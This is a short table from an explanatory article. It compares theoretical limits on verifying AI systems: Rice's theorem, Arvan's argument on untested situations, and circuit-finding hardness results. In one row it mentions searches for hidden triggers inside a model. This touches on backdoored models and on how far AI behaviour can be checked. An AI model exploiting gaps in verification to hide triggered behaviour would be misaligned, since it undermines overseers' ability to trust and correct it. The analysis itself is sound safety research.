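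### Assumptions and consequences

The arguments exclude quite different things:

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | The method must work for every program, with unlimited time and memory | A method that always decides how any program will behave | Proofs about particular systems, cautious checkers, and limits on an agent's steps and permissions |
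| Arvan's argument | Evidence is limited, and only a logical guarantee counts as knowledge | Certainty about situations that nobody has examined | Well-supported predictions, and searches for hidden triggers inside a model |
| Adolfi and colleagues on circuits | The method must work on every multi-layer perceptron, and NP-complete problems have no fast solution | A fast method that always finds the smallest circuit | Larger circuits that still help, and fast searches on networks with a helpful structure |
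| Méloux and colleagues on XOR | An explanation only has to meet the usual standards of fit | A guarantee that those standards pick out one explanation | Explanations that predict and control a network, and stricter tests to choose between them |
| Spelda and Stritecky on mistakes | Users don't know the safe responses, and certain logic puzzles take a long time to solve | A fast calculation of the worst-case number of mistakes, even approximately | Estimates of a model's actual error rate from tests |
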